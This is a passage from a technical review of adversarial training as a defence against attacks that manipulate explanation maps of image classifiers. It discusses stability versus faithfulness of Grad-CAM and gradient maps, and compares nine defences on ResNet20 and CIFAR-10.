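| CIFAR-100 | 61 (0.0) | 32 (15.7) | 34 (15.2) | 32 (15.9) |
| TinyImageNet | 53 (0.0) | 25 (10.8) | 27 (10.8) | 32 (10.7) |

On this measure, ordinary adversarial training made the maps harder to manipulate on every dataset. Across all the networks in the study, it lowered the share in 14 of 16 combinations of network and dataset, though most of the reductions on the small network were small. One exception was the small network on CIFAR-10, where the share rose from 40% to 59%. This rise may be specific to the maps used in the test, which multiply the gradient by the pixel values. On plain gradient maps, the share for the same models fell from 42% to 37%.

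The noise penalty did much less harm than it appeared to under the original measure. Outside MNIST, it changed the share on ResNet-18 by about two points. The earlier finding that this penalty makes maps easier to manipulate seems to come largely from the shorter starting distances.

Two models can still resist prediction attacks about equally well but differ a lot in how easily their maps move. On MNIST, the attacker closed 36% of the distance with the penalty and 12% with the reward, although accuracy under attack differed by only about two points. On Fashion-MNIST, the shares were 31% and 6%, with accuracies a point apart. This contradicts the strict claim that a model's resistance to prediction attacks determines how stable its maps are, but ordinary adversarial training could still usually help.

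Even the share of the distance to the target that the attack closes is an imperfect measure of stability. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack moved the maps 10.1 units closer to the target after ordinary adversarial training, compared with 7.9 after normal training. Neither figure gives the distance between an image's map before and after the attack. The landscape plots don't show that distance either, and random noise is a poor guide to the directions an attacker would choose.

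### What the view predicts

If ordinary adversarial training is enough, it should stop most prediction-preserving attacks as well as dual ones, and adding a map term to the loss should help little more. Models that better resist prediction attacks should also tend to have more stable maps. The training should protect many explanation methods because it isn't tailored to any of them, whereas a map term built around Integrated Gradients might protect only that method.

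If models need training on manipulated explanations, then attacks that change the explanation but preserve the prediction should often succeed against ordinary adversarial training, and adding a term for the explanation map to the training loss should remove this weakness. Testing this requires models with the same architecture and perturbation limit that differ only in their training loss. The attack has to optimise the map directly and run for enough steps, since a weak attack would make every kind of training look sufficient.

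## The case that a stable explanation need not be faithful

Even if adversarial retraining stops attackers from changing the explanation map, the map could still misrepresent the model. Yeh and colleagues defined separate measures of stability and faithfulness, and pointed out that optimising stability alone leads to an explanation that is the same for every input, which is perfectly stable but unfaithful.

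### Sensitivity and infidelity

Their measure of stability is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map $h$ when the input moves by at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(h,x,r) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\;\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|$$

This is the attacker's problem, except that the prediction is allowed to change. Yeh and colleagues estimated it from 50 random points per image, so their figures can only understate what a deliberate attack would achieve.

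Their measure of faithfulness is infidelity. A tester changes the input from $x$ to $x - I$, where $I$ is usually a substantial change such as removing a patch of the image:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(h,x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot h(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The product $I\cdot h(x)$ is the fall in output that the map predicts, and $f(x)-f(x-I)$ is the actual fall.

A map's infidelity depends on which changes the tester picks. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient has the lowest possible infidelity for changes to one feature at a time that shrink towards zero. The gradient can do badly for larger changes, even where it is perfectly stable. For example, the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a gradient of 0 at $x=2$, which is correct for small changes. But setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, while the map predicts no change, so the infidelity for that change is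 1.

To check whether infidelity matters to people, Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanation maps and judged which half the classifier was using. They were right 47% to 53% of the time with gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps, about what guessing would give, and 88% of the time with a map that minimised infidelity. That map had an advantage, though, because it was designed to compare the two halves of the picture.

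### How far the constant-map argument reaches

A constant map has a max-sensitivity of zero, the lowest possible, whatever the model does. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend lowering sensitivity only as long as infidelity doesn't increase.

The argument assumes that someone is free to choose any map, but in adversarial retraining the developer fixes the explanation method and changes the model. If a gradient map is the same vector $v$ throughout a region, it must also be accurate there, because the model in that region is $f(x) = v\cdot x + b$ and $v$ exactly predicts the effect of every change within it.

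Something similar holds when the curvature is merely low. If it is at most $L$ everywhere that the changes reach, a gradient map satisfies

$$\mathrm{SENS} \le L\,r, \qquad \mathrm{INFD} \le \tfrac{1}{4}L^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|I\|^4$$

Yeh and colleagues derive limits of this form, with a slightly looser constant in the second. Lowering the curvature lowers both limits, so stability and faithfulness mostly go together for gradient maps. But training usually controls the model only within a few brightness steps of each image, while hiding an object can change pixels by their full range. The model can therefore be nearly linear close to the image and curve sharply farther away.

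A map of a raw class score can also be stable without explaining the prediction. Suppose a model has two classes with scores $a(x)$ and $b(x)$, and someone adds $100\,x_3$ to both. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so no prediction changes. But the gradient map for either class gains 100 in its third entry. If the other entries are small, the map is now almost the same for every input and very hard to attack. It describes the score correctly but doesn't show why one class scored higher than the other. Training that penalises the angle between maps would favour this change. A map of the probability, or of the difference between the scores, would avoid the problem because the added term cancels.

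Grad-CAM maps are less tightly tied to the function because they use the network's activation grids, which can differ between two networks with identical outputs. Suppose a network has 8-by-8 grids and its final layer uses only the average of each grid. Suppose we add one grid with 64 in a corner cell and 0 elsewhere, and another with 1 in every cell, so that both average 1. (A convolutional network can build both from its biases and the zeros that pad the border.) If the class score gives them weights of $c$ and $-c$, their contributions cancel for every input, so the outputs and the gradient map do not change. But Grad-CAM adds $\tfrac{63}{64}c$ to the corner of its map and subtracts $\tfrac{1}{64}c$ everywhere else. If $c$ is large enough, the final ReLU leaves only the corner, for every image and under every attack.

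So the constant-map argument applies to Grad-CAM in principle. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything this extreme, but Grad-CAM maps can be wrong without any tampering. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Grad-CAM and most related methods still gave positive scores to that part.

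### Tan and Tian's trade-off

When Tan and Tian warn that a more stable explanation can be less faithful, their proof is about SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad's average gradient is exactly the gradient of a blurred model, $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,f(x+\xi)$. With a wider blur, the saliency map is more stable but describes a function further from the original. In *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) make the same point about smoothing methods in general, including Grad-CAM. They describe these methods as explaining a surrogate model, and call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap".

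Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness depends on the measure of faithfulness. For the rippled function $x_1 + 0.05\sin(100\,x_2)$ at $x_2=0$, SmoothGrad gives the second feature a score of $5e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$. The table shows the effect of increasing the noise $\sigma$. The attack moves $x_2$ by 0.0157, and the last column gives the error from using the map to predict the effect of changing $x_2$ by 0.1.

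| Noise $\sigma$ | Change in map under attack | Distance from true gradient | Error for a change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 5.00 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 1.97 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 4.32 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 4.94 | 0.03 |

As smoothing increases, the map describes the local slope less accurately but better predicts the effect of the larger change. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024), Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness amounts to distance from the gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. The plain gradient is perfectly faithful by that definition, so smoothing can only make the map less faithful.

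Yeh and colleagues used infidelity instead and got the opposite result. They prove that the infidelity of a smoothed map is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps nearby. $C_1$ is small if the model's outputs vary much less over the blurred region than the map's predictions do. $C_2$ is small if the errors of neighbouring maps have opposite signs and cancel, as they do along the ripple. If the fraction is below 1, smoothing typically improves faithfulness as well as stability. (They state the theorem for $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but the fraction is positive only for $C_1$ below 0.25.)

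On MNIST, smoothing the gradient lowered its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, smoothing maps that multiply the gradient by the image lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94, while sensitivity stayed at 1.15. As Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose as the explanation approached the constant map.

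*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports a similar split for another smoothing method, MeTFA. Smoothing slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanation methods on the usual measures, but raised it considerably on measures designed to be robust to noise. The suggested reason is that unsmoothed maps overfit features that don't survive noise. That may be a good reason to prefer the smoothed map, but an auditor would want to see those features if the model's decision depends on them. Tadesse and colleagues cite evidence that people audit a model better with faithful explanations but reason better about what would happen in other cases with stable ones.

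None of this is direct evidence against retraining, because Tan and Tian's trade-off compares a smoothed map with a fixed model, whereas retraining changes the model. If the developer replaces $f$ with the blurred model $f_\sigma$, the plain gradient of the new model is identical to the old SmoothGrad map. The map, which described $f$ only inexactly, is now an exact description of the model in use. Any loss is now in the predictions, which may be less accurate than before. Tadesse and colleagues point out that faithfulness, stability, smoothness and simplicity can all reach their maximum together only for a linear function, and training that lowers curvature makes the model more nearly linear around each image.

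### What it means to restore an explanation

It is natural to say that a defence restores the correct explanation after an attack, but this could mean several things.

Stability could mean recovering the original explanation map from the manipulated image. Dombrowski and colleagues did this without retraining by computing the map on a copy of the network with softplus units and a low $\beta$. They found that a value of about 1 worked well, giving results comparable to SmoothGrad with much less computation. The recovered map resembles the one from before the attack, but it explains the smoothed copy, while the prediction can still come from the original network.

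A manipulated gradient map still shows the model's true slope at the altered image, so the map has no error for a defence to correct. The mistake is to read the slope at one point as the reason for a decision about the whole picture, and the attack exploits the difference between the two. Retraining can make that reading safer by giving the model nearly the same slope at all the points that look alike to a person.

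Retraining produces a different model, however, and a map that is faithful to the new model may reveal nothing about the old one. Whether this matters depends on what the map is for. If a lender rejected an applicant last year using the old model, a map from the retrained model can't explain that rejection. If the lender uses the retrained model for new decisions, its map is the relevant one, whether or not it resembles the old one.

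If a lender keeps the old model for decisions and uses a stable copy only for explanations, the explanations may misdescribe how the decisions were made, because two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. One of Yeh and colleagues' bird-and-frog models used the picture and the other used the caption, yet both had an accuracy above 95% on their own test data. When picture and caption agree, the models will usually give the same answer, but a faithful map of one would be badly misleading about the other.

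### Choosing a reference map

These meanings correspond to different reference maps in the training loss. A loss that compares the attacked map only with the same model's clean map lets training change what the model's predictions rely on, and the map can change accordingly. Such a loss is reasonable for gradient maps, where stability over a region requires the model to be nearly linear there. It is riskier for Grad-CAM, because the network can lower the penalty by rearranging its activations without changing what its predictions rely on.

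Hahnemann and colleagues, who train towards the original model's map $h_0$, also evaluate hardened models against it. With $h$ for the hardened model's map, they report

$$\mathrm{Fid} = \mathbb{E}\,D\big(h_0(x),\,h(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Dev} = \mathbb{E}\,D\big(h_0(x),\,h(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Lower scores are better for both. Despite its name, this "explanation fidelity" measures how closely the new model's clean maps resemble the old model's, not how faithful they are. A model can therefore score worse because it has stopped relying on a brittle texture.

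A model can also match the old saliency map without making decisions the way the old model did. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) raised this concern about a method that trains a child model to reproduce its parent's map. The child might imitate the map only superficially, particularly if the map comes from a local method like Grad-CAM. The reviewer didn't think this was likely, but suggested testing for it by altering the pixels that the map ranks lowest and measuring how much the child's performance changes.

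Fragile gradient maps make poor references for another reason. If the developer treats the rippled function's map at $x_2=0$, which is $(1,5)$, as correct and trains a new model to have that map throughout the neighbourhood, the new model must equal $x_1 + 5x_2$ there, up to a constant. Moving $x_2$ from 0 to 0.02 then changes the output by 0.1, compared with 0.045 in the original, because training has extended a slope that the original happened to have at one point to the whole neighbourhood.

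### Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training

The case for annotations is that neither of these references says anything about what the model ought to use. Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training (EGAT), which Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, therefore adds a guide map $M(x)$ of the regions that should matter. With their weights, the loss is

$$\ell(x) + 0.5\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big) + 0.2\,\|h(x)-h(\tilde{x})\|_2\Big] + B\big(h(x), M(x)\big) + R$$

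The bracket keeps the predictions and Grad-CAM maps stable under an attack on the prediction. $B$ is the binary cross-entropy between the map and the guide. $R$ trains the model on blends of two images from the same class, requires the map of a blend to match the blend of the two maps, and penalises large scores.

In most of the experiments, however, the guide was a greyscale copy of the input image rather than a human annotation. Chen and colleagues chose it because annotations are expensive and brightness and contrast often follow the outlines of objects. But a greyscale image has high values wherever the picture is bright, so for a black dog on snow, this guide trains the model to produce an explanation that marks the snow as important.

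Chen and colleagues tested EGAT on eight datasets, four of photographs from different sources and four of wildlife pictures from different camera locations. Its accuracy under attack was far higher than that of seven rival methods. On the LabelMe photographs, for example, it was 55.7%, compared with 7.3% for the best rival. The rivals did not include the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The guide map doesn't explain the gain, because when Chen and colleagues removed the guide term and kept the rest, accuracy under attack on LabelMe was still 55.7%, and on five of the eight datasets it was higher than with the guide.

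The table reports two measures of faithfulness, each with and without the guide term. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the most important regions reduces the correct class's probability, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much keeping only those regions reduces it, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, no guide | Comprehensiveness, guide | Sufficiency, no guide | Sufficiency, guide |
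|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| LabelMe | 26.3 | 19.7 | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| SUN09 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 25.2 | 34.2 |
| VOC2007 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 19.3 | 29.6 |
| Location 38 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 26.3 |
| Location 43 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 41.9 | 65.5 |
| Location 46 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 33.1 | 52.1 |
| Location 100 | 59.7 | 86.5 | 43.2 | 51.3 |

The guide improved comprehensiveness on four of eight datasets and worsened sufficiency on six. Only Caltech101 clearly improved on both measures, yet Chen and colleagues conclude that guidance significantly improves interpretability.

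One experiment used human-labelled guides and measured accuracy on photographs from other sources. Compared with the greyscale guide, they raised accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007, from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 38.2% to 40.2% on LabelMe. This suggests good annotations can help a model use features that carry over to new pictures. But keeping the greyscale guide and replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad gave nearly the same gain on SUN09 and a slightly larger one on LabelMe. The experiment did not measure whether human guides made the maps more faithful.

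The theory behind EGAT doesn't establish whether a stable explanation is faithful either. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the prediction can change when only the background changes. This limit depends on the gradient with respect to the background and on how fast that gradient can change. The proof treats the explanation map as the gradient, but the main experiments train on Grad-CAM maps, which can improve without the gradient changing.

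The objection to annotations is that a map matching people's expectations may not describe the model. An annotator would mark the bird in a captioned picture of a bird, even if the model reads only the caption. For that model, a map that highlights the bird is wrong. Training the map to match the annotation helps if it makes the model start using the bird, because the map is then accurate as well. If the model still uses only the caption, the training does harm, because the new map hides a fault that an accurate map would have exposed. A developer could tell which has happened by replacing the caption with one for a different animal and checking whether the prediction changes.

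## Which training stops the attacks, and what it costs

Hahnemann and colleagues tested both kinds of training against prediction-preserving attacks, the point on which the rival views differ most. Ordinary adversarial training stopped almost all of these attacks, while most of the explanation-aware methods designed to stop them failed. This is nearly the opposite of what the case for training on manipulated explanations implies. One explanation-aware method did work, though, and it kept much more of the model's accuracy than ordinary adversarial training did.

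### How the comparison worked

They trained three copies of ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They kept 10,000 of the 50,000 training images for tuning the defences and tested on another 10,000. Each copy classified at least 91.57% of unaltered images correctly. They then hardened each copy in nine ways. Three were ordinary adversarial training methods (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART), and three were the extensions with map terms (X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART). The seventh was a Grad-CAM version of Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR), the method of Chen, Wu and colleagues. The last two, ATEX and the cosine robust criterion (CRC) of Joo and colleagues, don't run an attack during training.

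The explanation-aware methods had an advantage in these tests. For each kind of attack, Hahnemann and colleagues trained a separate X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART and RAR model on the same kind of attack used to test it. The ordinary models had been trained only against attacks that cause wrong predictions, and the same models were used in every test.

The attacker knew the model's weights and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Each attack ran for 500 steps in the tests, compared with 200 in explanation-aware training. For every hardened model, the researchers ran 100 trials to find the best step size and balance between the prediction and the map. Without this search, a defence could look strong only because the attack's settings suited a different model. These searches, one for each of the 435 models they trained, took up most of the computation. Repeating the whole study would take about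 16,320 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

They measured the effect on the maps in three ways. With $h^t$ for the attacker's target map, $\tilde{x}$ for the altered image and $D$ for the mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{For} = \mathbb{E}\,D\big(h(\tilde{x}),\,h^t\big), \qquad \mathrm{FR} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{1}\big[D(h(\tilde{x}),\,h^t) < \tau\big], \qquad \mathrm{Vul} = \mathbb{E}\,D\big(h(\tilde{x}),\,h(x)\big)$$

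$\mathrm{For}$ is the average distance from the target, which a defender wants to be large. $\mathrm{FR}$ is the fooling rate, where $\tau$ is the cut-off for counting a map as fooled. $\mathrm{Vul}$ is the average distance between a model's clean and attacked maps, and it can also be used for attacks without a target.

To set $\tau$, seven annotators looked at maps from an undefended model and from an ATEX model, and labelled each one as close to the target or too far from it. The majority decided. For the square, Fleiss's kappa was 0.73 (this measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then tried every threshold from 0.02 to 0.20 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one that maximised

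$$\sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}(t)\cdot\mathrm{TNR}(t)}$$

$\mathrm{TPR}$ is the share of maps labelled close that fall below the threshold $t$, and $\mathrm{TNR}$ is the share of the others that fall above it. The resulting threshold for the square was 0.084. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation that extends the study, notes that the labelled maps were not spread evenly over the range of distances. The exact threshold therefore matters for methods whose average distance is near 0.084, but hardly matters for the clear successes and failures.

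### Prediction-preserving attacks

In this test, the attacker tried to make the Grad-CAM map show a square, which looks nothing like a normal map. The last column gives the correlation between a model's clean and attacked maps, where 1 means that the attack left the map's pattern unchanged.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Fooling rate (%) | Distance from square | Correlation, clean and attacked map |
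|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.8 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.89 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 0.3 | 0.185 | 0.90 |
| MART | 74.6 | 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.91 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0 | 99.9 | 0.022 | 0.52 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1 | 0.2 | 0.149 | 0.91 |
| X-MART | 83.5 | 69.2 | 0.069 | 0.70 |
| RAR | 87.1 | 98.3 | 0.032 | 0.43 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 30.8 | 0.114 | 0.50 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 38.4 | 0.094 | 0.53 |

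The attack succeeded almost every time against X-PGD-AT and RAR, even though both were trained on exactly this attack, with a penalty on this kind of change. It almost always failed against the three ordinary models, which were not trained on manipulated maps. At least for Grad-CAM, this contradicts the simplest argument for training on manipulated explanations.

X-TRADES is the exception because it stopped the attack as well as ordinary training did but lost only 3.8 points of clean accuracy, compared with 12.1 for TRADES and 15.8 for PGD-AT. On 10,000 unaltered images, the undefended model would make about 810 mistakes, X-TRADES 1,190, TRADES 2,020 and PGD-AT 2,390. In their abstract, Hahnemann and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 5 to 22 points for all the techniques, but X-TRADES in this test and ATEX, which lost 4.1 points, both fall below that range.

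The ranking was similar when the attacker only wanted the map to change as much as possible. The average change was 0.329 without a defence and between 0.017 and 0.023 for the ordinary models. An X-TRADES model trained on this untargeted attack had an average change of 0.037 and a clean accuracy of 85.3%. X-PGD-AT and RAR again gave almost no protection, with changes of 0.303 and 0.294.

"Prediction-preserving" is a slightly misleading name for the attack in these tests, because the attacker pushed each image towards its correct label even when the model had originally got it wrong. Accuracy was therefore higher under attack than on clean images, rising from 76.1% to 95.9% for PGD-AT. On roughly a fifth of the images, the attacker was partly correcting a mistake instead of keeping the prediction fixed. This can't have hidden much of a weakness on the other images. Even if PGD-AT had originally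 classified every fooled image correctly, the fooling rate among the images it originally got right would be only about 0.4%.

The results for ATEX and CRC may reflect the set-up more than the methods. Their creators designed both for gradient-based maps and did not test them on Grad-CAM. According to Noppel, the only available ATEX settings were for LeNet, a much simpler network. CRC lost almost 15 points of clean accuracy here, although Joo and colleagues reported a loss of about one point on CIFAR-10. Its fooling rate also varied a lot between the three copies, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

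### Attacks that also change the prediction

In the dual attack, the attacker wanted a wrong prediction and a square map.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Fooling rate (%) | Correlation, clean and attacked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.01 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 35.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 0.86 |
| MART | 74.6 | 38.0 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
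| X-PGD-AT | 77.8 | 26.0 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| X-TRADES | 81.4 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| X-MART | 80.4 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.92 |
| RAR | 82.1 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 0.91 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 3.7 | 22.2 | 0.50 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 1.3 | 31.1 | 0.26 |

All seven methods that run an attack during training, including X-PGD-AT and RAR, kept the attacker's square out of the map. But the attacker could still cause wrong predictions on most images. Even MART, the best of the nine methods on this measure, got only 38% of attacked images right.

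ATEX and CRC barely protected the predictions, which is unsurprising because neither trains on wrong predictions. Explanation-preserving attacks gave similar results. Accuracy under attack was 31% to 38% for the seven methods that train on attacks and below 3% for ATEX and CRC.

Accuracy was higher when the attacker targeted only the prediction, not the map, at 45.5% for PGD-AT, 41.2% for TRADES and 49.1% for MART. At full strength, a prediction-only attack would lower accuracy at least as much as the dual attack, because it could use the same altered images. The one tested was probably weaker, perhaps because it used a different loss or fewer steps. The dual attack's figures are therefore a better guide to how safe the predictions are.

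### Whether ordinary training is superior

Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training is better than the specialised defences. This seems right as general advice for a developer who has to choose one method without knowing the attacker's goal. Models given ordinary adversarial training did well in every test, had the highest accuracy under dual attack and needed less computation. X-PGD-AT, the most direct way to add a map term, failed badly in the test where it should have helped most.

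However, this claim is too strong if it covers every explanation-aware method. X-TRADES kept 8.3 points more clean accuracy than TRADES under the prediction-preserving attack with the square, while protecting the map equally well. Its maps also changed less than those of TRADES under four of the five kinds of explanation attack. Most of these differences are small, but they don't favour ordinary training. A developer who worries only about misleading maps, like those that might send a clinician to the wrong biopsy site, could reasonably prefer X-TRADES. But its predictions are almost unprotected, with an accuracy of about 10% under a prediction-only attack.

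Under dual attacks, the explanation-aware models seem to strike a different compromise between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack than TRADES does. Compared with TRADES, RAR had 2.3 points more clean accuracy and 3.0 points less accuracy under attack, and X-TRADES gained 1.6 points and lost 2.3. A developer can make a similar trade within TRADES by lowering the weight on resistance. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, reports that raising this weight from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under one attack from 51.3% to 58.0%. Isolating the effect of the map terms would require comparing TRADES and X-TRADES models with the same clean accuracy.

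The evidence is also narrow. It comes from a working paper about one explanation method, one small dataset and one small network. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the result to carry over to larger datasets and networks, but the experiments required too many resources for them to check. They can't draw conclusions about gradient maps or Integrated Gradients, where earlier studies found that map terms did help, although mostly against weaker attacks. The use of a square as the target may also affect the result. Noppel points out that plausible maps rarely have holes or sharp corners, and that the targets in these experiments were deliberately unlike normal maps. An attacker who only wants to shift importance from a truck to a nearby cloud needs a smaller change, which could be easier to achieve against a hardened model.

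### Why training on prediction-preserving examples may fail

Hahnemann and colleagues do not identify the cause, which may be undertraining. The explanation-aware methods used batches of 1,000 images and the ordinary ones used batches of 128, so ordinary training made about eight times as many weight updates per epoch (one pass through the training images). But when X-PGD-AT used prediction-only examples instead, with the same loss and batch size, its fooling rate under the prediction-preserving attack was 0.2%, so the kind of training example seems to matter more than the number of updates.

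Prediction-preserving examples may teach the wrong lesson about predictions. In the one-layer model with weights $w$, ordinary adversarial training minimises $g(-y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)$. If the attacker pushes the score towards the correct label instead, the sign of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ flips:

$$g\big(-y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

Suppose that $y\,w\cdot x = 1$ and that the model gains extra weights that leave $w\cdot x$ unchanged for this image but raise $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from 0.5 to 1. In ordinary adversarial training, the logistic loss rises from 0.47 to 0.69, which discourages the change. On the helpful examples, the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.13, so training on them encourages the sensitivity to small perturbations that an attacker needs.

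The real attack mainly targets the map, so this pressure is weaker than in the example, and the map penalty counteracts it. Still, the results for X-PGD-AT are consistent with this effect. Its prediction loss uses only altered images, and after training the model classified 100% of those correctly but only 71% of clean ones. The model may have learned to predict the label partly from the perturbation.

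The results for the other methods roughly fit the same explanation. The KL term in TRADES and its extension, X-TRADES, penalises predictions on altered images that differ from those on clean images, even when the altered images give better predictions. This should discourage the model from relying on helpful perturbations. X-PGD-AT and RAR have no such term, and the attacker fooled 99.9% and 98.3% of their maps, respectively. X-MART includes the term but gives it little weight for images that the model already classifies confidently, and its fooling rate was 69.2%. X-TRADES applies the term in full, and its fooling rate was 0.2%.

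Four methods are too few to settle the question, particularly as they differ in other ways. Only X-TRADES computes its classification loss on clean images. It also put a weight of 8 on keeping the clean and altered maps alike, compared with 4 for RAR. Hahnemann and colleagues describe their version of RAR as X-TRADES without the term for the original model's maps, but the formulas they give also differ in both prediction terms. Removing those terms one at a time would take little work and could help show why one method failed and the other worked.

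### Why ordinary training may protect Grad-CAM

The other half of the puzzle is why training on predictions alone keeps the maps stable. Part of the answer may be that Grad-CAM is unusually close to the prediction in this network. ResNet20 averages each of its final grids $A^k$ over $Z = 64$ positions and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. If $v_k$ is that layer's weight for grid $k$ and $b$ is its constant, the class score is

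$$f = b + \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of $f$ with respect to each cell of grid $k$ is $v_k/Z$, so the Grad-CAM map of the class score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_{ij})$. Before the ReLU, the map's cells add up to the class score, apart from the constant.

To cause a wrong prediction, an attacker has to lower the sum of the map's cells for the correct class or raise it for another class. Lowering all 64 cells by 0.1 would reduce the score by 6.4. Training that prevents such a drop therefore tends to make the cells hard to change, which also makes it harder to draw a square in the map. The cells of a plain gradient map don't add up to the score, and the gradient can change a lot while the score barely changes.

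This doesn't guarantee a stable map, because a perturbation can lower one cell and raise another by the same amount. That leaves the score unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't directly penalise it. The scores in an Integrated Gradients map also add up to a change in the output, yet ordinary training gave those maps only part of the protection that training with a map term did. If the sum does matter, the result may depend on the architecture. In networks with several layers after the last grids, the gradients that weight the grids can change with the input, so an attacker can manipulate them too.

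### Computing time

Hahnemann and colleagues measured the following times for one epoch on a machine with two consumer graphics cards. Each total is the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs they list for the final settings.

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 91 | 10 | 15 minutes |
| MART | 95 | 10 | 16 minutes |
| TRADES | 96 | 10 | 16 minutes |
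| X-TRADES | 589 | 10 | 1.6 hours |
| X-MART | 606 | 10 | 1.7 hours |
| X-PGD-AT | 607 | 10 | 1.7 hours |
| RAR | 612 | 10 | 1.7 hours |
| CRC | 120 | 200 | 7 hours |
| ATEX | 757 | 200 | 42 hours |

Explanation-aware training takes about six times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Nearly all the extra time goes into creating the altered images, because each attack takes 200 steps instead of 7, and each step has to compute a map and differentiate it. The difference is larger with 500 steps.

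CRC takes longer overall than explanation-aware training because it needs so many epochs, even though each epoch takes little time. The figure for ATEX is partly due to its implementation, which, unlike those of the other methods, could not split the work of creating altered images between the two cards.

Tuning adds more computing time. The researchers used published settings for the ordinary methods, but for X-PGD-AT and RAR they tried 30 combinations for three epochs each, which at these speeds takes about 15 hours for one model and one kind of attack. X-TRADES has more weights to balance and needed 60 combinations, or about 29 hours. That is a lot for a small network and 32-by-32 images, though a developer would do it only once, and the finished model runs as fast as any other ResNet20. If X-TRADES really saves eight points of accuracy, the extra day of computing may be worth it.

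### Changes in the clean maps

Hardening also changed the maps of unattacked images. The average correlation between a hardened model's maps of these images and the original model's was 0.73 for PGD-AT, 0.78 for TRADES and 0.71 for MART. At a correlation of 0.73, the old map accounts for only about half of the variation in the new one. The X-TRADES model from the square test scored 0.70, even though its loss includes a term for staying close to the original maps, with a weight of only 0.5. ATEX scored 0.76 and CRC 0.34.

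X-PGD-AT also scored 0.34. Oddly, its attacked maps had a correlation of 0.93 with the square and 0.52 with its own clean maps. This suggests that the clean maps had come to partly resemble the square. If so, training against the attacker's map left traces of that map in the model's normal explanations.

It is hard to say how bad a correlation of 0.73 is, because Hahnemann and colleagues don't report how much the maps would change after ten more epochs of normal training, or how similar the maps of their three undefended copies were to one another. Part of the change may also come from differences in the models' predictions. PGD-AT is 15.8 points less accurate than the original model, so the two must disagree on at least 15.8% of the images. If each map explains its own model's prediction, the maps for those images explain different classes and should differ.

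### Why resisting attacks lowers accuracy

All nine defences made the models worse at classifying normal images. In ordinary adversarial training, this happens partly because a model cannot safely use features that help predict the label but change under small perturbations. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Tsipras and colleagues with showing that accuracy and resistance to attack can conflict for some kinds of data, and Ilyas and colleagues with tracing the conflict to these features.

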